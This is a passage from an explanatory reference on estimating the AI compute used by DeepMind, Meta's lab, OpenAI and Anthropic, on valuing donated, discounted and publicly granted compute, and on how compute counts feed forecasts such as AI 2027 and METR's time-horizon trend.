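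From Alphabet's spending, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's research compute is roughly 1 million H100e, but it considers this evidence weak and doesn't use it directly in its model. The model assigns DeepMind about 970,000 H100e for research and consumer products together, or 57% of the compute Google uses internally. Alphabet's spending therefore suggests a higher share, as does a SemiAnalysis estimate that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind training. That would be 1.37 million H100e, or 80% of the half used internally, leaving only about 340,000 for the Gemini app, search, advertising, translation and maps. This looks too low, because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses a great deal of AI compute. The 57% is in effect a compromise between these considerations.

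Google disclosed no Cloud share for 2024, so Epoch AI applies a single share of 44% to Google's running fleet, which gives DeepMind 420,000 H100e, and calls this a "fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's apparent 3.8-fold growth in 2025 therefore comes mostly from the 3.6-fold growth of Google's running fleet, and we can't tell from it whether Google gave the lab a larger share.

### MSL's share of Meta

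Meta had no cloud division in 2025, so MSL competed for chips mainly with the rest of Meta. Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements users see, are large AI models that support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year.

| Step | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Meta owns | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87 to 2.84 million |
| Share in operation | 74% | 62 to 91% |
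| Running chips | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31 to 2.29 million |
| MSL's share | 52% | 33 to 81% |
| MSL's part of Meta's own chips | 892,000 H100e | 531,000 to 1.52 million |
| Rented chips | 91,000 H100e | 0 to 279,000 |
| MSL's compute | 996,000 H100e | 606,000 to 1.64 million |

The 52% share is a guess. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes recommenders, rather than to generative AI. That doesn't limit MSL's share, because the core business also includes non-AI spending. In an example from Epoch AI, 51% of capital spending goes to the core business and 70% goes to AI of any kind. Generative AI then gets 49% of capital spending and recommenders get 21%, so generative AI gets 70% of the AI spending.

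Other evidence suggests that MSL has about half of Meta's compute. Industry commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to MSL. Half of the additions would give MSL half of the total only if it already had half of the older chips. If MSL started with the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2024 and received half of the growth in running chips, it would have about 830,000, or 48%. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised MSL "industry-leading levels of compute", which supports a higher share, but he gave no number. Epoch AI describes its own range as "vibe-sy".

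Rented chips add little, because most of the cloud capacity Meta signed for in 2025 had probably not started by December. The deals, with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, are worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully active. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate for their contract. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of the rented capacity was running at the end of 2025, and assigns whatever was running to MSL.

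### Why the medians don't multiply exactly

The figures in these tables don't always add up exactly. For example, MSL's 892,000 and 91,000 add up to 983,000, but the published total is 996,000. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that each published figure is the median of many simulated results, so the final figure is calculated from the simulated final results and not from the medians of earlier steps.

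Suppose a lab has two independent sources of chips, each equally likely to supply 1, 2 or 6 units. The nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12, so the median total is 7, even though each source has a median of 2 and the two medians add up to 4. Meta's rented capacity is similarly skewed, since it can't fall below zero but could be far above its median.

If the inputs were independent and each were lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the product of their medians would equal the median of their product, apart from rounding and sampling noise. Epoch AI's chains of multiplied inputs come close to this, which is why the discrepancies are only 1 or 2%.

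Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for Google's fleet, its operational share and DeepMind's share gives about 750,000 H100e, and multiplying the high ends gives 3.4 million. The published range for DeepMind is narrower, 1.01 to 2.55 million, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends.

### What belongs to the lab

Epoch AI's totals cover the compute used for research, training and running each lab's models, even when another division manages the product. Compute that Google Search uses to generate answers with Gemini counts toward DeepMind's total, but compute used to rank advertisements does not. This allows a fair comparison with OpenAI, whose total includes the chips that run ChatGPT. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is unclear what to count when DeepMind's research improves Google's older products, or when a model generates video or images.

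The right boundary depends on what the count is for. Judging by Alphabet's accounts, DeepMind's research compute alone was perhaps 0.8 to 1 million H100e. Google could in principle also give DeepMind all of the half of its chips that it uses internally. Adding the chips that run Gemini for Cloud customers would bring the total to about 2.3 million. The remaining 1.1 million served Cloud's other business, much of it under contracts that Google can't drop as easily.

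Google's managers can move an internal chip from Search to DeepMind without a new contract. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes Search, Cloud and DeepMind competing for TPUs, and some researchers feel they lose out to paying customers. Access to chips also affects which projects DeepMind's researchers pursue and which leaders they align with. Google told the newspaper that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute.

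If managers can reassign chips within weeks, a year-end count may miss the period that matters. Suppose Google lent DeepMind 400,000 H100e for a three-month training run that ended in November. The December count would not include them, and they would raise DeepMind's average for the year by only 100,000, although the run would have used all 400,000. The largest model DeepMind could train therefore depends on how much compute Google could spare for a few months, which the figure of 1.58 million doesn't show.

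DeepMind's share of Google's compute may have fallen in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (2026) argues that Google Cloud, headed by Thomas Kurian, has beaten Gemini in the competition for compute. This is an analyst's judgement and isn't based on a published split of compute between the two.

Alphabet's third-quarter results, released in October, fit that account but don't settle it, because the figures cited here don't measure DeepMind's share of Google's chips. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, while advertising revenue rose 11%. Part of the Cloud growth came from selling TPUs outright, and those chips leave Google's fleet. Gemini may also have contributed, since Alphabet's interfaces for its own models were handling more than four times as many tokens (the units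 of text a model processes) as a year earlier.

Raising Cloud's share from 50% to 55% would by itself lower the estimate of DeepMind's total by only about 2%, because DeepMind is assumed to have a substantial part of both Cloud's share and the rest. The total would fall much further if the new Cloud capacity went mainly to outside customers, because DeepMind's part of Cloud's share would then shrink too. Later counts must also include the capacity that Google rents from SpaceX, if DeepMind uses any of it, and exclude any capacity that Meta sells to others.

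### Two rankings

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google alone at roughly a quarter. Among the five leading developers, the order changes when the count follows use:

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent (H100e) | Used by the lab (H100e) | 90% range for use |
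|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 554,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Google clearly owned more chips than Meta, since even the low end of its range, 4.25 million, is well above the high end of Meta's. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in compute used is less certain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply a little under a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. The same calculation implies about a 5% chance that MSL had more than OpenAI, although Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented.

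Epoch AI warns that when two estimates share a source of error, their overlapping ranges can make a ranking look more uncertain than it is. The estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind both depend on deployment lag. A longer lag would mean that more of Google's chips are uninstalled and that OpenAI's mix of chips is older, which lowers both estimates. This shared error has little effect on the comparison, because most of the uncertainty about DeepMind comes from how Google divides its chips, and the OpenAI estimate has no similar uncertainty.

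## Donated, discounted and publicly granted compute

Some developers get compute from outsiders free or below the market price. The spending method estimates zero compute for a developer that relies entirely on donations, and too little for one with a large discount. Other suppliers invest in a developer on the understanding that it will spend much of the money on their cloud services. That compute already appears in the developer's spending, so an analyst who adds the investment to the spending counts it twice.

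The table gives typical terms for each kind of arrangement, though individual agreements vary.

| Arrangement | What the developer receives | How long | Purposes | Priority | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or discounted cloud credits | Credit in dollars, usually at list price | A fixed term | Often research only | Depends on the supplier's spare capacity | The supplier, or either side |
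| Investment tied to cloud spending | Money, part of which returns to the investor | Until the developer has spent the committed amount | Any workload | That of a large paying customer | Neither side easily |
| Allocation on a public supercomputer | GPU-hours or node-hours | One project or allocation period | The approved project | A queue or a reservation | The computing centre or funding agency |
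| Volunteered machines | The use of chips while their owners leave them connected | No fixed term | The project's own software | Below the owner's other uses | Each owner, at any time |

### Microsoft's discounted compute for OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, with Amazon's cloud division among its donors. GeekWire, a technology news site, examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In one of them, a slide deck from August 2016, Microsoft described OpenAI's deal with Amazon as $50 million of computing for $10 million. That contract was up for renewal that September, and Microsoft wanted to replace it.

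*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* describes a non-binding term sheet in which Microsoft offered OpenAI compute worth $60 million at list price for $10 million over three years. The compute was for non-profit research, and OpenAI would owe the full $10 million even if it used less. Microsoft would choose where the machines were located, based on capacity and availability. OpenAI would start with a share of a preview cluster and get access to more GPUs as new clusters opened in late 2016 and early 2017.

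The offer was for dollars of credit at list price, so it did not fix the number of chips or hours. Each dollar buys more hours if the supplier cuts its list price, and the credit cannot be used until the supplier has machines free.

Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, objected to a clause that required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. He suggested that Microsoft donate spare computing time, with no contract and no obligation on either side to continue. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had originally wanted only spare capacity, but its team "wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". Four days later, Microsoft offered to drop the marketing duties and let either side end the deal at any time.

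Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work* reports that OpenAI eventually got $60 million of computing for $10 million, the same price as in the term sheet. It is less clear which exit terms the final arrangement kept. A right to terminate at any time would have made the credits unreliable for planning a project two years ahead.

OpenAI also couldn't get more compute at the same price. Microsoft executives noted how quickly OpenAI was using up the discounted compute, and in August 2017 Altman asked for much more, worth about $300 million at list prices by his estimate. At the 2016 discount, that would have cost OpenAI $50 million. Microsoft refused, and one executive called the cost a "non-starter", according to GeekWire. OpenAI used Google's cloud for the project instead. An analyst who knew the 2016 price and OpenAI's fundraising would have overestimated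 how much compute the company could add, because the discount applied only to the amount Microsoft was willing to subsidise.

### Three valuations of the same compute

The Microsoft package had a list price of $60 million, and OpenAI paid $10 million for it. Replacing it on the market would have cost something in between, since large customers rarely pay list price.

Public discounts give a rough idea of the replacement cost. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that Google publicly offered about 56% off certain GPU services to customers who committed for three years. This discount is from the 2020s and a different cloud, so it can only illustrate the calculation for 2016.

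| Valuation | Whole package | Value of the gift, after the $10 million payment |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $60 million | $50 million |
| Replacement cost, at 56% off list | $26 million | $16 million |
| Price paid | $10 million | 0 |

In this illustration, the $50 million that GeekWire describes as a discount on commercial value was worth about a third of that amount to a customer who could have got the public discount.

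The valuation affects how many chips an analyst would infer from a bill, but not how many were supplied. Suppose the list price was $1 per GPU-hour. The package then contained 60 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,280 GPUs for three years. An analyst who saw only the $10 million payment and divided it by the list price would infer 380 GPUs, a sixth of the true number. Dividing by the price after a 56% discount would give 865, still far too low. These proportions hold for any list price.

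These figures also assume that OpenAI used all its credits. If it had used only half, it would still have owed $10 million, so it would have paid a third of the list price instead of a sixth.

List price is the right valuation for converting credits into hours, because a supplier deducts credits at list price. The price paid shows how much cash the developer spent on compute, and the replacement cost shows how much more it would need if the gift ended. But a developer with little money might not replace the compute at all. Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI could fund some of the $300 million expansion but "not that much".

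Buying hardware may also be cheaper than renting it. In July 2017, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that expanding its cluster from 600 to 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. If running costs stayed at that level, the 4,400 additional GPUs would cost about $28 million over three years, so 2,280 would cost about $15 million. The GPUs he priced may not have been equivalent to Microsoft's, but his estimate is another reason to treat the $50 million with caution.

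The choice of valuation affects how large Microsoft's discount looks beside OpenAI's other funding. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) puts Musk's donations to the non-profit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. The discount equals more than a third of these donations combined if valued at list price, and about an eighth if valued at the illustrative replacement cost.

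American accounting rules come closest to replacement cost. Under Topic 958 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's code, a non-profit records contributions at fair value, including gifts in kind such as free use of equipment. Fair value is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in an orderly market. When a non-profit pays less than fair value because the supplier intends a gift, it records the difference as a contribution. If the Microsoft package had a fair value of $26 million, OpenAI's accounts over the three years would show $26 million of computing expense and $16 million of donated compute, although it paid only $10 million in cash.

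The rule makes audited accounts a better source than cash payments, but some gifts will still be hard to find in them, because an accountant has to decide how much of a discount is a gift and how much pays for something in return. Microsoft's slide deck listed a "halo effect" for its GPU service and a new audience of developers among the benefits of supplying OpenAI. If that publicity was worth $16 million to Microsoft, OpenAI had no gift to record. Form 990, the tax return that most large American non-profits publish, excludes donated services and the donated use of equipment from contributions, so an analyst who relies on it may miss compute that the audited accounts include.

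### Investment that returns as cloud spending

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion that year on top of an earlier $550 million. Both companies also sold cloud services to Anthropic. The FTC calls the resulting flow of money "circular spending" and collects the publicly reported amounts as of January 2025:

| | Amazon | Google |
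|---|---|---|
| Investment in Anthropic | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Anthropic's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic committed more money to Google than Google invested in Anthropic, so at least $450 million of the commitment would have had to come from revenue or other investors. The initial Amazon deal was close to an exchange of shares for computing. The FTC found more generally that the cloud companies were to a significant extent investing "through the provision of cloud computing".

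Internal documents that the FTC obtained suggest that the investments and the cloud spending commitments were linked. One cloud company listed a large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. One of the cloud companies has claimed publicly that a separate team made the investment decision and that the cloud commitment was a separate deal. Even if separate teams negotiated the two agreements, a developer that must spend the money with its investor cannot spend it on another company's chips.

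These investments differ from donated credits in what the developer can use them for. The FTC found that developers could spend the committed money on training, serving customers and storage. The investments were also harder to withdraw than credits, because the cloud company had received an interest in the developer in return. The cloud company risked less than the size of its investment suggests. One company noted that if its partner failed to raise enough money, it could resell the infrastructure built for that partner or use it internally.

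The spending method includes compute that a developer buys from an investor, because the developer pays for it. Adding the investment to the spending would count the same money twice. If an investor puts in $4 billion and the developer spends it all on the investor's cloud, the developer gets $4 billion of compute, not $8 billion. At the roughly $1.95 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic in 2024, $4 billion buys about 2.05 billion H100e-hours, enough to run 234,000 H100e for one year or 58,500 for four years. The second figure is about a quarter of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2024.

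Circular deals also make prices less reliable. The FTC found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, although it did not study the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately. Part of a discount may be compensation for shares or for a promise to use the investor's chips. A developer may also accept a higher price for compute in return for a higher valuation of its shares. A price per H100e-hour taken from such a contract shouldn't be applied to a developer that rents from an unconnected supplier.

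The investments have grown since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has now invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, whose current cloud contracts are worth many times that amount. Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, but that $30 billion of it depends on milestones. Analysts should exclude conditional investment when estimating a developer's current purchasing power.

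### Allocations on public supercomputers

Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs the Alps supercomputer, released Apertus, a family of open language models, in September 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the launch of Alps triggered the decision to build Apertus. The project therefore started from an available machine rather than a budget for buying compute.

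Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Apertus* (2025), the models' technical report. Each contains a GPU with the same peak speed as an H100, so the machine amounts to about 10,750 H100e. Running without interruption, the chips could supply 94 million GPU-hours a year. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the production run for the largest Apertus model used over 6 million GPU-hours in roughly three months. That is about 6% of Alps's annual capacity, or a quarter of its capacity over three months.

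The training compute can be estimated from the GPU-hours. Assuming the run achieved 30% of the chips' 16-bit peak:

6 million × 3,600 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The general formula in this reference uses the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak, so the equivalent utilisation would be 15%. Utilisation of 25 to 40% of the 16-bit peak would give 5.3 to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation as the central estimate. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply 6 million H100-hours in about three and a half hours.

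No invoice would let an analyst calculate these figures from spending. Replacing 6 million H100-hours would cost about $8 million at the $1.34 per GPU-hour that Epoch AI assumes for long contracts in 2025. A developer that needs thousands of GPUs for only three months would probably pay more, and at $3 an hour the cost would be $18 million. The choice of price also matters for laws that value training compute at market rates.

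The project's successor shows that an allocation can be much larger than the training run it supports. The team was allocated 9 million GPU-hours over the whole project, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records roughly 2 million in its logged production runs, of which 1.5 million went to the main training stages of the 70-billion-parameter model. The logs omit some training phases, as well as experiments, evaluation and the final stages that adapt a model for users.

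Nine million GPU-hours is equivalent to 1,027 GPUs running continuously for a year, and 2 million is equivalent to 228. The larger figure is the better measure of the team's compute because it includes experiments and evaluation, which are part of developing a model. The smaller figure is closer to the training compute of the released models, but these runs continued the training of existing models, so the computation that produced those earlier models has to be added.

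The American equivalent for many academic researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which matches research projects with computing, data, models and tools from public and private providers. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation said that NAIRR had supported more than 800 projects since 2024 and had more than 25 private-sector partners. A new operations centre will coordinate the providers. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with a partner in Texas.

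The numbers of projects and partners cannot be converted to H100e, because a project may be a small class exercise and a partner may contribute data or software. But the NSF reports one gift in a usable unit, a promise of one million H100-hours to NAIRR from the cloud company Voltage Park. That is enough to run 114 H100s for a year. If NAIRR divided the hours equally among 800 projects, each would get 1,250, enough to run eight H100s for six and a half days. As with rented chips, the hours count only toward the compute of the projects that use them.

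The definition of a GPU-hour also needs checking. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines GPU-hours as elapsed time multiplied by the number of GPUs, but gives elapsed time multiplied by the number of virtual machines as an alternative. If each virtual machine has eight GPUs, the second definition gives an eighth as many hours for the same work.

Supercomputing centres may also award node-hours, where a node is a server. OLCF (2026), which runs the US supercomputer Frontier, lists an award of 470,000 node-hours to one astrophysicist's project. At four GPUs per node, as on Alps, that would be 1.88 million GPU-hours.

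### Turning GPU-hours into chips

Dividing an allocation by the length of the period gives the average number of GPUs it can keep running. The 6 million GPU-hours of the Apertus run could be used in these ways:

| Period | Hours | GPUs running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,760 | 685 |
| Three months | 2,190 | 2,740 |
| One month | 730 | 8,200 |
| Ten days | 240 | 25,000 |

Alps could not provide the last option because that would take more than twice as many GPUs as Alps has. Anyone reporting a grant of hours therefore also needs to report the largest number of GPUs that the developer can use at once.

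The other three options supply the same number of GPU-hours, but they are not equally useful for a training run. With 685 GPUs, the developer waits a year for the result. At the rates of algorithmic progress cited in *GATE*, a competitor that started a one-month run eleven months later could use methods 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient and finish on the same day. A slow run also delays every decision that depends on its outcome. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. Final training runs now last months, but his argument still applies to the experiments that precede them.

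A large cluster loses more compute to failures than a small one doing the same training run. Suppose that a GPU fails once in every 50,000 hours of operation, that any failure stops the whole run, and that restarting and repeating lost work takes half an hour. A run of 6 million GPU-hours will then have about 120 failures, whether it lasts a year or a month. In the year-long run, each failure idles 685 GPUs, and the total loss is 41,000 GPU-hours, or 0.7%. In the one-month run, each failure idles 8,200 GPUs, and the total loss is about 490,000 GPU-hours, or 8%. The engineers on Alps had to build a more resilient platform for Apertus partly because faults disrupt training so easily.

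For a single training run, receiving the same number of GPU-hours over a shorter period is usually better, as long as the chips have fast enough links and the software scales. For serving users, a longer period is better. A model that needs 600 GPUs every day can run for a year on 685 GPUs, but 8,200 GPUs for a month would leave it with no hardware for the other eleven months.

The nominal conversion also assumes that the developer uses every hour. Time in a queue doesn't usually consume GPU-hours, but it shortens the period in which the developer can spend them. If the allocation expires, the remaining hours are lost. Consider a grant of 6 million GPU-hours that lasts a year, on a machine that lets the project use at most 1,000 GPUs at once. If the project spends 40% of the year waiting in queues, the calculation is:

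| Step | GPU-hours | Equivalent GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 6.00 million | 685 |
| Used before expiry: 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.6 | 5.26 million | 600 |
| Productive, after a 15% loss to idle reservations and failed jobs | 4.47 million | 510 |

The project ends up with about three-quarters of its nominal compute. If the utilisation rate already covers the whole reserved period, including restarts, the last deduction should be left out because it would subtract the same lost time twice.

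A reservation removes the queue but creates idle time, because nobody else can use the GPUs while the project prepares its next job. *Apertus 1.5* excludes idle reservation time from its energy estimate, which suggests the project had some. To the computing centre, those GPUs were occupied during that time, although they did no work for the developer.

### Machines lent by volunteers

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using machines from contributors around the world. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without prior approval. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) presents the project as the first large-scale experiment to train a model of this size collaboratively with reinforcement learning, a method that reinforces a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks.

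Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because they can generate attempts independently. A contributor downloads a copy of the model, runs it on a set of tasks and sends back the results, which are small files of text and scores. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes and takes about eight and a half minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Each GPU on Alps has a 200-gigabit-per-second link that could transfer the same data in under three seconds. In conventional training, chips exchange data of this order at every step, so slow links would leave most volunteered machines idle.

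A count of volunteered H100e is valid only for work that tolerates slow connections, and it has to allow for machines that come and go. Suppose 2,000 machines, averaging 0.4 H100e each, have joined a project. Their nominal total is 800 H100e. If each is online 30% of the time and 90% of their results pass the project's checks, the usable amount is 216 H100e.

Counting accepted results avoids most of these assumptions. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for a model of this size. If volunteers generated 100 billion accepted tokens, they would have contributed about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for the largest Apertus model. That figure would leave out the training updates and the earlier training of the model the project started from, which may have taken far more computation on someone else's machines.

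Prime Intellect's earlier *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) argued that pooled machines could eventually exceed any centralised training facility, though it acknowledged that open-source AI had not yet gathered enough compute to match the largest closed labs. It cited Bitcoin as a precedent, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 GW in 12 years. That is over five times the power that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025.

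Bitcoin mining shows that payment can attract a great deal of hardware, but it is weaker evidence about training. Mining machines need to exchange very little data, and most use specialised chips that can't train a model. Miners also earn money from the work. If a training network grows by paying its contributors, its compute is no longer donated, and the payments will appear in spending data like those for any other rented compute.

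## Compute counts in AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the compute the leading developers will have. A forecaster usually wants to know the largest training run a developer could carry out, how much compute it would have for experiments, and how fast both are growing. A count of the developer's chips gives only a total on one date, so the forecaster has to assume how the developer divides that total and how quickly it will rise.

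Some forecasts don't need a count for each developer. *GATE* is solved as if a single planner chose how much the world invests in AI and how to split the compute between training and inference, so a world total is enough. A forecast of how many large models will exist also needs the distribution of compute, because the same total could produce a few enormous models or many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses this distribution as one of its inputs and projects 10 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

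### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which lists the owners and users of compute separately. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on the owner list, OpenAI and Anthropic are on the user list, and Google and Meta are on both. The user list divides Google and Meta each into AGI development and everything else. The two lists don't always match. Dean expects xAI to use exactly the compute it owns, but his figures for the end of 2027 have it owning 9% of the world's compute and using 12%.

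Dean forecasts the world total from chip production. Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and the number produced grows 1.65-fold, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together these give growth of about 2.25-fold a year, from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in December 2027. The largest two or three AI companies each reach a share of 15 to 20%. For a leading company that starts at about 5%, the share grows around 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows:

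2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year, or about 39-fold in three years

Epoch AI's later estimates provide a check on the forecast's starting point. All figures are for the end of 2024 and are in H100e. Those for Google and Meta in the first column come from Dean's percentages.

| Developer | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 from power, 506,000 from spending |
| Google's AGI development | 510,000 | 420,000 |
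| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 |
| Meta's AGI development | 340,000 | 248,000 |
| xAI | 200,000 | 167,000, Colossus only |

Dean's figure for OpenAI falls between Epoch AI's two estimates, but Dean's figure for Anthropic is 72% higher than Epoch AI's. Dean included a new Amazon cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, which would come to 270,000 H100e at about 0.67 H100e per chip. That is more than Epoch AI's median for Anthropic's entire fleet. Much of the difference may therefore come from when the cluster started running.

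Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 adds up the chips produced each year without deducting those not yet installed. The comparable figure from Epoch AI is therefore the 20 million H100e sold, which is 11% higher. Comparing the forecast with the 12 to 16 million H100e that were probably running would wrongly make it look too high.

The same choice affects OpenAI's share. Epoch AI puts it at 10 to 15% of running compute, above the 9% that Dean forecast for the leading company in the second half of 2025. As a share of chips sold, however, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e was 8.7%, almost exactly what Dean expected. The forecast average for 2025, 1 million H100e, was also close to the average of about 900,000 that steady growth between Epoch AI's two year-end figures would give.

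To reach 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027, OpenAI would have to grow its compute 2.9- to 3.4-fold a year, which is slower than its 2025 growth as estimated by the power method. The forecast is harder to check in gigawatts. Dean expects the leading company to draw about 10 GW, and OpenAI has forecast low double digits. But Dean's figures imply at least 1,500 H100e per megawatt, while OpenAI had about 890 at the end of 2025. Unless newer chips raise that ratio as much as Dean expects, OpenAI could meet the forecast in gigawatts but miss it in H100e.

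### From the total to the largest training run

Dean derives the size of each training run from the company's total. For Agent-1, a fictional model trained from July 2025 to February 2026, the steps are:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| World compute | 18 million H100e |
| Leading company's share | 9%, or 1.62 million H100e |
| Share of that used for training | 40%, or 648,000 H100e |
| Length of the run | About 8 months, or 5,840 hours |
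| Utilisation of the 16-bit peak | 30% |
| Training compute | About 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The first two steps were nearly right, yet the result is eight times the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known. In February 2026, AI Futures Project reached a similar verdict on its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Across all quantitative measures, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but it stressed that developers disclose very little about this.

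The third step is the most likely source of the error. Dean assumes that the company spends 40% of its compute on training and puts all of it into one model at a time. But inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and final training runs appear to take less than half of the rest. Those runs therefore probably used less than a quarter of the total, spread over several models.

Renting from several suppliers can further limit the size of the largest run. Dean estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100s in one cluster in 2024 and thinks its other chips, at different suppliers, were probably too poorly connected to allow a larger run. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of that year was four or five times as large as that cluster. Dean expected developers to work around this limit by spreading a run over two or three data centres.

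The forecast for experiments depends even more on how the company divides its compute. Dean forecasts that training's share will fall from 40% in 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. The company's average compute would grow 60-fold, from 250,000 to 15 million H100e, but training compute would grow 30-fold and experiment compute 525-fold. Even a perfect count of the company's chips would not reveal an error in either share.

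AI Futures Project has since changed the basis of its forecasts. Its August 2026 update describes a model that predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses measured AI performance to set the effective compute required for this milestone, so the predicted dates depend on how fast developers' compute grows and their methods improve. The new timelines were slightly shorter than the previous ones.

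### A forecast that uses only growth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

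Their model starts with two equations. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is the algorithmic factor that turns training compute into effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective training compute. The second makes algorithmic progress depend on experiments, with β allowing for ideas that become harder to find. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute also stay in proportion to each other, the two equations combine into:

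growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as a halving. Because both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant over that period. The forecast then needs only one ratio from the past:

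future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the horizon had been doubling every seven months and compute growth then fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon would double every fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same methods at several sizes. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% once they adjusted for how efficiently each model was trained. They don't consider this decisive, since the returns seemed to decline for the largest models.

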